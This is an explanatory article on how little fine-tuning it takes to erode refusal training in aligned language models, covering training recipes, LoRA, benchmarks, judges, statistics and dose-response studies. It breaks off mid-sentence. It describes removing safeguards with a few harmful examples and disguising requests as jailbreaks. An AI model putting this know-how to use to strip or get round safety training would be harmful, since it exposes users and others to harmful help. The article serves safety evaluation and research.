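# How little fine-tuning it takes to erode refusals in aligned language models

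## What refusal training adds and what fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, usually on a much smaller set of examples and for a narrower purpose, such as answering customers' questions for a shop. The models people fine-tune are often aligned, meaning that their developers have given them extra training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes with only a handful of examples and sometimes with examples that contain nothing harmful. Someone building a customer service model can therefore end up with one that also answers requests the original developer trained it to refuse.

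### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because either can follow a question on a web page.

Turning a pretrained model into an assistant takes a second phase of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later ones are based on. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. This step is called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and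 the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The ranking and the reinforcement learning together are called preference training. The three sets of prompts were tiny compared with the pretraining text, yet the contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many.

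Later recipes keep the same order of stages but use different methods. In direct preference optimisation, the developer trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward model is replaced by a fixed rule that checks each answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised tuning followed by preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. The amount of training data has grown a great deal since 2022. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 recipe, which it reuses, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

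Developers teach refusal in these same steps by including safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals as the target answers. One of Olmo 3's safety sets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples, or about 0.5%. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used a language model to write training answers that refuse clearly and then point to a legitimate alternative, and its standard mix paired 5,000 safety prompts with 5,000 ordinary ones. Training on refusals alone risks over-refusal, where the model also turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

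A refusal is a response that withholds the harmful help a request asks for, and it need not be a flat no. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits any safe help the model can still give. Such a model may answer part of a doubtful request and leave out anything a person could act on, so counting apologies would give a wrong measure of how often it refuses.

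In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusal training adds by putting harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each released stage of its training. A second language model judged whether each answer gave substantive help. On the SORRY-Bench test set, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the pretrained model to 3.0% after supervised tuning. On another test set, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%.

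The 61% of the pretrained model's replies outside the 39% may include rambling or off-topic ones, which count as safe because they give no substantive help, as well as refusals. A model that loses its refusals can also score above 39%, because a model that has learned to answer well but not to refuse can do more harm than one that has learned neither. One Olmo 3 variant, which its developers trained for general tasks by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, reached 55.7% on the same test.

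The later stages of Olmo 3's training did not improve on the supervised stage. Preference tuning raised the unsafe rate, and the finished Instruct model's rate was 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on AILuminate. The SORRY-Bench difference from the supervised stage is small enough to be chance, but the AILuminate rate doubled. Refusals can weaken during a developer's own training, before any customer fine-tunes the model.

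### What a round of fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers to given requests. It is the instruction-tuning step over again, with data that someone else has chosen. One training example is a request u together with a target answer a; many examples also carry a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the request. For m examples, the training minimises the loss

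L(θ) = −[log p(a₁ | u₁; θ) + log p(a₂ | u₂; θ) + … + log p(aₘ | uₘ; θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and p(a | u; θ) is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer a to request u. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) writes the loss this way, as the negative log-likelihood of the target answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum over tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the weights mostly in response to target tokens that the model was unlikely to write.

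The formula has no term for refusals. In harmful data, the target answers comply with harmful requests, so lowering the loss directly raises the probability of compliance. Safety data have the opposite effect. Benign data are collected for ordinary tasks and contain no requests that the model should refuse, so the loss is the same whether or not the model would still refuse a harmful request.

Training lowers the loss in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, works out which small change of the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest (the gradient gives this direction), and moves the weights that way. The learning rate sets how far they move:

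new θ = old θ − learning rate × gradient

Common optimisers rescale the gradient first, but the principle is the same. One complete pass through the data is an epoch. Ten examples in a batch of ten make one step per epoch, so five epochs are five steps. In batches of two, the same examples would make 25 steps over five epochs, so the number of examples alone doesn't fully describe how much training a model has had. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference notes that with larger batches the weights change less often, but each change is less noisy.

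Fine-tuning documentation can confuse epochs with steps. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* correctly defines an epoch as a complete pass over the data, but its web console instructions say to enter "the number of steps" in the field for epochs. Anyone comparing two fine-tuning runs should calculate the number of steps from the dataset size, batch size and number of epochs.

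### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. For a large model this is expensive, since the software must keep gradients and optimiser records for every weight during training, and each fine-tuned version takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper way. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

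W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the model chooses the rank r, which is small. In practice, a constant also scales the product BA. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until the first training step.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the size Hu and colleagues cite for GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B and A together hold 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 trainable weights, or one for every 1,536 in the original matrix. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at this rank, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

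*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, even though it trains far fewer numbers. Even at rank 1, LoRA gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 about 3 million trainable numbers, probably ample for a few hundred examples. After training, the user can add BA into W₀ and obtain an ordinary model of the original size. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect LoRA to leave refusals intact, but only experiments can settle whether it does. Comparisons between the two methods also need to account for the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the same rate can change a model too little under LoRA or too much under full fine-tuning.

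### Who fine-tunes, and what they control

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta has done with Llama and the Allen Institute for AI with Olmo. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the data, loss, training method and number of steps for fine-tuning, and whether to have the result tested.

Other developers keep the weights and offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model, and the customer can use that copy without seeing its weights. Customers can change few settings. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could change only the number of epochs. Google Cloud now also offers a learning rate multiplier and a choice of adapter size, which determines how many parameters training can change, and advises customers to leave all the settings at their defaults for a first job.

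Providers can also check the training data and the tuned model. Microsoft screens the data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harm, listed in its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, and blocks deployment if too many test cases in any category fail. The guide also advises customers to run their own evaluations, which is sensible because a model can pass a provider's threshold and still refuse less than it did before.

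Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. That seems right about how the data affects the weights. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because the provider can still decline to run a tuned model that fails its tests, and nobody can do that with downloaded weights.

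OpenAI is also phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Microsoft, by contrast, is giving its existing customers more time to fine-tune two OpenAI models, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on its Foundry blog. Some of the best-known experiments on closed models used OpenAI's own service, so anyone who wants to repeat them on current models will have to use another provider or open weights.

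### Accident, intent and dose

Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its refusals by accident or on purpose. Qi and colleagues imagine a person who fine-tunes an aligned model as a tutor for high-school students and takes no precautions, trusting the developer's safety training to carry over. The tutor may teach well, so the loss of refusals is easy to miss until a student asks for something outside the syllabus. In deliberate removal, a person chooses data to eliminate the refusals. The content of the data does not always reveal whether the removal was deliberate, since Qi and colleagues also showed that this can be done with examples that contain nothing overtly harmful.

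Judging the risk that fine-tuning will erode refusals by accident takes different evidence from judging the risk that someone will remove them on purpose. For accidents, the average result of several runs with typical data and ordinary settings is informative. That average is little help in judging the risk from someone who is trying to remove the refusals, because they can keep trying until something works. The relevant measure is then the worst result a determined effort can produce. A safeguard that easily passes a test for accidental erosion may still fail against a deliberate attempt.

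In both cases, the question is how the response depends on the dose. The dose is the amount of fine-tuning, which researchers measure in examples, training steps or the harmful share of the data. The response is the change in the harmful compliance rate between the starting model (the model before this fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned one. This rate, also called the attack success rate or the harmfulness rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The doses that build and break refusals can differ greatly. Olmo 3's developers used more than ten thousand supervised examples from a single safety set, while Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten harmful examples could break the refusals of two other aligned models. No single number of examples marks the point at which refusals give way, because the dose also depends on the learning rate and the number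 of epochs. The significance of a five-point rise in harmful compliance also depends on whether the model started at 3% or 20%.

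## Measuring refusals before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a tester sends the same harmful requests to the starting model and the fine-tuned model under the same conditions and compares how many each one answers. The tester chooses the requests and a judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply complies. The tester should also measure how often each model refuses harmless requests and how well it does ordinary tasks. Published studies differ in all of these choices, some of which can change the result as much as the fine-tuning does.

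For N harmful requests x₁ to x_N, with replies y₁ to y_N, the harmful compliance rate is

harmful compliance rate = [c(x₁, y₁) + c(x₂, y₂) + … + c(x_N, y_N)] / N

where c is the judge's verdict, 1 if the reply complies and 0 if it does not. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate in essentially the same way.

### Choosing the harmful requests

Qi and colleagues built their test from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories of prohibited use, such as malware, fraud and privacy violation. They left out a few prohibited uses, including tailored legal advice and medical diagnosis, because the aligned models mostly answered those requests before fine-tuning, leaving few refusals to lose. Later papers call this test HEx-PHI, but they do not all use the same version. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning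 for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses a version with 300 requests in ten categories.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that ten earlier test sets had about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. To cover topics more evenly, their *SORRY-Bench* has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 categories, which range from hate speech to unqualified legal and medical advice. An aligned model can start with a high compliance rate, partly because many developers allow some of these topics. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the requests and Llama 3 70B with 35%. The change in compliance after fine-tuning is therefore more informative than the fine-tuned model's rate alone.

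HarmBench is a test for comparing attacks and defences. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with background text that makes the request more specific. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for development and ask people not to tune attacks or defences on the rest.

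*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) collects 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. Each request has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so a judge can tell whether a response answers the request or only appears to.

The benchmarks agree only in part. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well safeguards survive changes to a model's weights, found correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 between increases in the StrongREJECT score and increases on three other safety tests. This level of agreement is enough to detect a large loss of refusals, but two tests could easily give different results for a small one.

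### Judging the replies

The simplest judge searches each reply for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and counts every reply without one as compliance. It misses refusals that are worded differently. It can also count a reply as a refusal when the model gives harmful instructions and then remarks that the activity is illegal. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* still uses this method, with a list of about 30 phrases.

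Qi and colleagues gave the same GPT-3.5 Turbo replies to five judges. The table shows the percentage of replies each judge flagged before and after fine-tuning in two experiments. The starting rates differ because the experiments used different system prompts. Alpaca is a large general-purpose set of instructions and answers.

| Judge | Before | After 100 harmful examples | Before, Alpaca system prompt | After one epoch on Alpaca |
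|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the usage policy | 1.8 | 91.8 | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Keywords | 4.6 | 90.9 | 11.2 | 44.6 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0 | 10.3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Detoxify | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last three are moderation tools that mainly look for toxic or explicit language, and polite instructions for a fraud contain neither. Anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the model was still largely safe. Keyword matching and the GPT-4 judge gave similar results for the model trained on harmful data, but differed by 13 points for the one trained on Alpaca. Part of that gap arises because the GPT-4 judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 and Qi and colleagues count only the 5s, which excludes half-hearted compliance.

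To check the GPT-4 judge, four of the researchers rated 400 replies. When the ratings were reduced to harmful or not harmful, theirs agreed with the judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Xie and colleagues compared judges on a larger scale, using 7,040 replies that they had labelled by hand. Under their definition, a reply complies if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. A reply that agrees to help but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on 2,640 of the labels, and it reached a kappa of 0.81 on the rest, slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.79. It took about 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took 260. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, reached only 0.39, and keyword matching reached 0.37.

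The comparison favours the trained Mistral judge, which learned from the same kind of labels. The HarmBench classifier scored only 0.53 in this test, but Souly and colleagues found it almost as accurate as their own judge on a different set of replies. A tester should therefore read some of the fine-tuned model's replies and check that the chosen judge rates them sensibly.

### The StrongREJECT score

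A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions as the same thing. Souly and colleagues use a graded score instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A language model judges each reply. It sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. If the reply is not a refusal, its score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a reply rated 4 for specific (0.75) and 3 for convincing (0.5) scores 0.625. Refusals and incoherent replies both score 0.

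Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies that four models gave, mostly to disguised requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge overestimated it by 0.21, and the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. Keyword matching did badly because disguised requests often produce replies that neither refuse nor help. Its error may be much smaller with plain requests and a fluent model, as the close match in the second column of the table suggests.

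An average StrongREJECT score reflects both how often a model complies and how useful its answers are, so it can't be read as a compliance rate. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.300 on HEx-PHI after one epoch on Dolly, another general-purpose instruction dataset. The model could have answered 30% of the requests with a perfect score, or 60% with a score of 0.5, and refused the rest.

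### Testing both models under the same conditions

The system prompt alone can change how often a model complies before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, before any fine-tuning, complied with 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of Qi and colleagues' requests, depending on which dataset's system prompt they used. They therefore kept the same system prompt when testing the starting model, during training and in the final test. If a tester uses the developer's default prompt for the starting model and a new one for the fine-tuned model, the result combines the effects of the prompt change and the fine-tuning.

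The chat format also affects measured refusal rates. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's turn, which test software can easily omit. Xie and colleagues found that without the markers, Llama 2 and Gemma complied with requests 7 to 30 percentage points more often, while Llama 3 models hardly changed.

The maximum length allowed for a reply can also affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that it changed attack success rates by up to 30% under keyword matching, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. Limits still vary, and *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* allows 256 tokens in one of its safety tests and 512 in the other.

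A control run can show whether the training data or the training procedure caused a change. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, loaded their models at reduced numerical precision and trained them with LoRA, and either step might have weakened refusals by itself. So they also trained a Llama model on its own answers to the datasets' questions. It complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than the starting model, and far less often than the model trained on the datasets' original answers. The content of those original answers therefore seems to have caused most of the increase in harmful compliance.

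Testers can't control every condition when they use a hosted model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the tuned models complied less often on average than the starting model, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign text, almost certainly because ten of the SORRY-Bench requests are for such text. They finished the experiment with the other 430 requests.

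### Over-refusal and task ability

A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero but is useless, so testers also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains ten types of safe question, with 25 of each, that resemble unsafe ones, for instance by using the word "kill" about a computer process. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts with small changes of wording. The researchers sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers replies that first decline and then answer.

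On XSTest, Llama 2 70B Chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with highly unsafe ones, so models need to be tested on both kinds. If a model complies with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning but refuses more safe questions, it may have become more reluctant in general. XSTest cannot be used to estimate how often real users would meet a needless refusal, because its questions are unusual by design.

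Evaluations need to measure task ability because a damaged model's safety scores can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, they found models that seemed very harmful based on their StrongREJECT scores but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

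### When the fine-tuned model stops writing sentences

A model can also do very well at its new task and still be impossible to test in the usual way. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five benign datasets: Alpaca, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, which varied the rank and the layers that received the added matrices. They then tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources, including all 440 from SORRY-Bench and the 200 unsafe questions from XSTest.

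The training answers in ARC are single letters, and those in BoolQ are "true" or "false". Models tuned on these sets often gave the same kind of answer to a harmful request. A single letter gives no help, yet Llama Guard 3, the main judge in the study, marked many such replies unsafe. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuning on ARC raised the share of unsafe verdicts from 27.0% to 48.7%. It also raised accuracy on ARC from 78.2% to 86.9%, so checking only task performance would not have revealed the problem. Tuning the same model on BoolQ instead lowered the unsafe share to 5.2%. We can't infer much from either change about whether the model would still refuse if it wrote in sentences.

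Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety result. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text. It is low for ordinary prose and high for fragments and gibberish, and is measured here with GPT-2, an older model. They also suggest rewriting the safety test in the format of the task, so that a model tuned on multiple-choice questions gets harmful requests in that form. This seems the better test for a model that will only work in that format.

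Their conclusions also changed with the judge. They scored the models tuned on Alpaca, which write ordinary sentences, with both Llama Guard 3 and the SORRY-Bench judge. The SORRY-Bench judge generally marked more responses as compliant than Llama Guard marked as harmful, which makes sense because a model can answer a dubious request safely. For the smallest Llama model, however, harm sometimes fell between the first epoch and the fifth while compliance rose.

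The choice of requests also mattered. After training on mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less harmful than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on 500 clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. A paper that used only one of these sets could have reported an improvement or a loss, depending on which it used.

### Plain and disguised requests

Most of the compliance rates so far come from plainly worded harmful requests. A jailbreak disguises the same request, for example as a role-play or a hypothetical story. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as changing the surface of the prompt while keeping the harmful intent. Refusing plain requests and resisting jailbreaks are separate properties. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a search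 that found between 830 and 1,330 cases, depending on the model, in which the model refused a plain request but answered a disguised version of it.

Fairly ordinary rewording can have large effects. Xie and colleagues rewrote each SORRY-Bench request in 20 ways and tried the 8,800 new requests on eight models. Persuasive wording raised compliance in nearly every case, often by more than 40 points. Turning instructions into questions lowered it slightly in six of the models. Simple ciphers usually lowered it too, because most of the models could not decode them and replied with nonsense. An average over all these versions would be hard to interpret.

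In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets. They tested each version's resistance to jailbreaks with three automated methods that search for a wording the model will answer. The starting model complied with 18.8% of these reworded requests on average. After training on Alpaca or on engineering, legal or cybersecurity data, the average was between 20.0% and 21.7%. For the two models trained on harmful datasets, it was 42.5% and 61.7%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a loss of general ability does not explain the higher compliance rates.

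The legal and cybersecurity results are weak evidence of the increased vulnerability that the paper reports. The rates for individual methods are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 requests per method. The largest rise after non-harmful training, 5 points, would then be four requests. The rises after harmful training would be 17 to 39 requests per method and are clearly real. The experiment therefore shows that harmful data weakens jailbreak resistance, but leaves open whether these ordinary datasets do.

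Other researchers now report results for plain and disguised requests separately. *Objective Matters* (2026) tests every request plain and in five disguises, at several points during fine-tuning. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* uses 100 plain requests and 165 disguised ones in one of its tests. Answers to disguised requests need a judge that assesses their content, because Souly and colleagues found that the disguises that most reduced refusals also tended to make the answers worse.

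### How much chance can explain

A model that complies with none of 330 requests may still comply with some requests of the same kind. If its true rate is p and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no compliance at all is (1 − p)³³⁰. This drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/330) ≈ 0.009

A perfect score on 330 requests is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same limit. The limit is 9.5% for a single category of 30 requests and 26% for a SORRY-Bench category of ten, so a perfect score in one category is weak evidence.

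Larger effects are easy to detect. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca for one epoch, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 1 of Qi and colleagues' 330 requests (0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 1.7%). Afterwards, it complied with 53 (16.1%, with an interval of about 12% to 20%). Chance in the choice of requests is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Because both models received the same requests, the tester can assess smaller changes by counting only the requests on which the verdict changed, in each direction. If fine-tuning had no effect, changes towards compliance and towards refusal would be equally likely. Suppose Pandey and colleagues' rise of four requests consisted of four changes towards compliance and none towards refusal. Chance alone would put all four changes in the same direction one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). With six changes, it would do so one time in 32.

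Average scores have a margin of error too. Souly and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, 313 requests give an average StrongREJECT score accurate to within 0.05 at 90% confidence. They consider their set too small to be the only measure of a model's safety.

These calculations account only for chance in which requests the test includes. Fraser and colleagues studied two other sources of chance, the random seed and the temperature. The seed fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, five times each with different seeds, and saved the model after every epoch. With the control runs, this gave 150 fine-tuned versions, which they tested on SORRY-Bench.

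In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings. The usual 95% interval around the lower result would run from 69% to 77%, so someone who trained only the first model could have confidently ruled out the 82% that the second seed produced.

Temperature had a smaller effect. The Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a single pair of tests could have shown the opposite. Testing one model five times at 0.7 gave different compliance rates each time, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the starting models. One model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote the racist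 text on another.

The size of the rises in this study deserves some caution because the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which would have had fewer refusals to lose. The variation between runs is informative whichever versions were used.

Which repetitions are worth running depends on the question. A company deploying one fine-tuned model can test that model several times at the sampling temperature its users will get. A researcher who wants to show that a dataset or training method preserves refusals also has to repeat the training.

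## How many harmful examples it takes

In 2023, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples. Others have since had similar results with 30 to a few hundred examples, in models including GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Researchers know much less about the effect of fewer than ten examples, and about whether the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the training data.

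### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from Anthropic's public dataset of attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. They drew sets of 10, 50 and 100, checked by hand that every example was harmful, and made sure that none appeared among the 330 test requests. They then trained two aligned models on each set for five epochs, using OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo and full fine-tuning for Llama 2 7B Chat.

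Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1.8% of the test requests. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, it complied with 88.8%, 87.0% and 91.8% respectively. With the same numbers of examples, Llama 2 7B Chat went from 0.3% to 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. Because the test requests were new to the models, the results show that they had become willing to answer harmful requests in general, rather than memorising particular answers.

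Llama's compliance rises steeply and then flattens. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was already flat at the smallest number of examples tested, so the experiment doesn't show where its rise begins. Differences along the flat part mean very little. Llama's gap between 50 and 100 examples is one request out of 330, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's dip between 10 and 50 is six requests. Both are much smaller than the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds. Llama's rise from 50.0% to 80.3% is 100 requests, which is hard to attribute to chance.

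The height of the plateau depends partly on counting only the replies that the judge rated 5 out of 5. After 100 examples, Llama's average rating was 4.54, and 80% of its replies scored 5, so the remaining 20% must have averaged

(4.54 − 0.80 × 5) / 0.20 = 2.7

Before fine-tuning, when the model refused nearly everything, its average score was 1.06, so many of the replies outside the 80% were not clean refusals. The same calculation for the ten-example model gives an average of about 2.2 for the half of its replies that did not score 5. The 50% figure therefore understates how much its refusals had eroded.

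It is also unclear whether the larger sets raised compliance by giving the model more variety or more training. With the batch size Qi and colleagues used for Llama, ten examples took five training steps and 100 took 50, so both increased together. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs for the 100-example set, the compliance rate changed little. This suggests that extra steps add little once the set is that large, but it doesn't show whether more passes over the same ten examples would have raised Llama's compliance rate from 50% to 80%.

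### Other models from 2023

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a longer dose-response curve in the same month, in *Shadow Alignment*. They trained Llama 2 13B Chat by full fine-tuning and tested it on 200 harmful questions from three categories left out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of them. It answered 93.0% after training on 50 examples, 99.5% (all but one) after 100, and all of them after 500 or 2,000.

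Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned seven other models, from five organisations and with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 100 examples. Their compliance rates rose from between 0% and 25.5% to between 98.0% and 99.5%. By the paper's count, Llama 2 Chat's developers had used about 100,000 examples to make it safe, a thousand times as many. The training data were entirely in English, but the tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

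One of the eight models was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Qi and colleagues also used. After 100 harmful examples, it answered 98.5% of Yang and colleagues' questions, while Qi and colleagues measured 80.0%. The two teams used different training examples, numbers of epochs and test questions. They also counted answers differently. Yang and colleagues filtered out refusals by rule and checked the rest by hand, so a half-hearted answer could count in their study but not in the other. The results differ by 18.5 points even though the model and the number of examples were the same, so comparing results across papers is a poor way to rank models.

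GPT-4 was no harder to change. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained it on 340 harmful examples through OpenAI's service. It complied with 4 of 59 test requests (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate is about 86% to 98%. The four requests it answered before fine-tuning included one for tax advice and one for an article promoting gambling, so the original model had few serious failures.

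In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4 on random portions of the same data. About 30 examples brought the compliance rate close to 100%, though more of the answers came with warnings against acting on them. As in the other two studies, the first few dozen examples remove most of the refusals, and later ones make the answers more fully compliant.

These tests may somewhat overstate how well the fine-tuning removes refusals, because Zhan and colleagues drew the 59 test requests from the same two collections as the training requests. They also wrote 16 more demanding requests, and the tuned model still refused six of them when asked directly. The plateau near 100% may therefore not hold for unfamiliar kinds of request.

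In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune the largest open-weight model in the 2023 studies on a single GPU for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the tuned one refused five (0.6%). Its scores on two general tests did not fall. They withheld the dataset and the exact method and don't give the number of examples, so readers can't place the result on a dose-response curve. It does show that training a small set of added weights was enough to remove nearly all refusals, even in a model this large.

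### Number or share

All four studies trained only on harmful examples. Someone who fine-tunes a model on customer conversations or web text is more likely to have a few harmful examples among thousands of ordinary ones. Whether 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 do as much damage as 100 on their own depends on how the effects of the harmful and ordinary examples combine during training.

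Suppose a training set has N examples, h of them harmful, and training runs for E epochs in batches of B. That makes E × N / B steps, and on average a fraction h / N of each batch is harmful. If each step averages over its batch, the harmful examples' total contribution to the change in the weights is roughly

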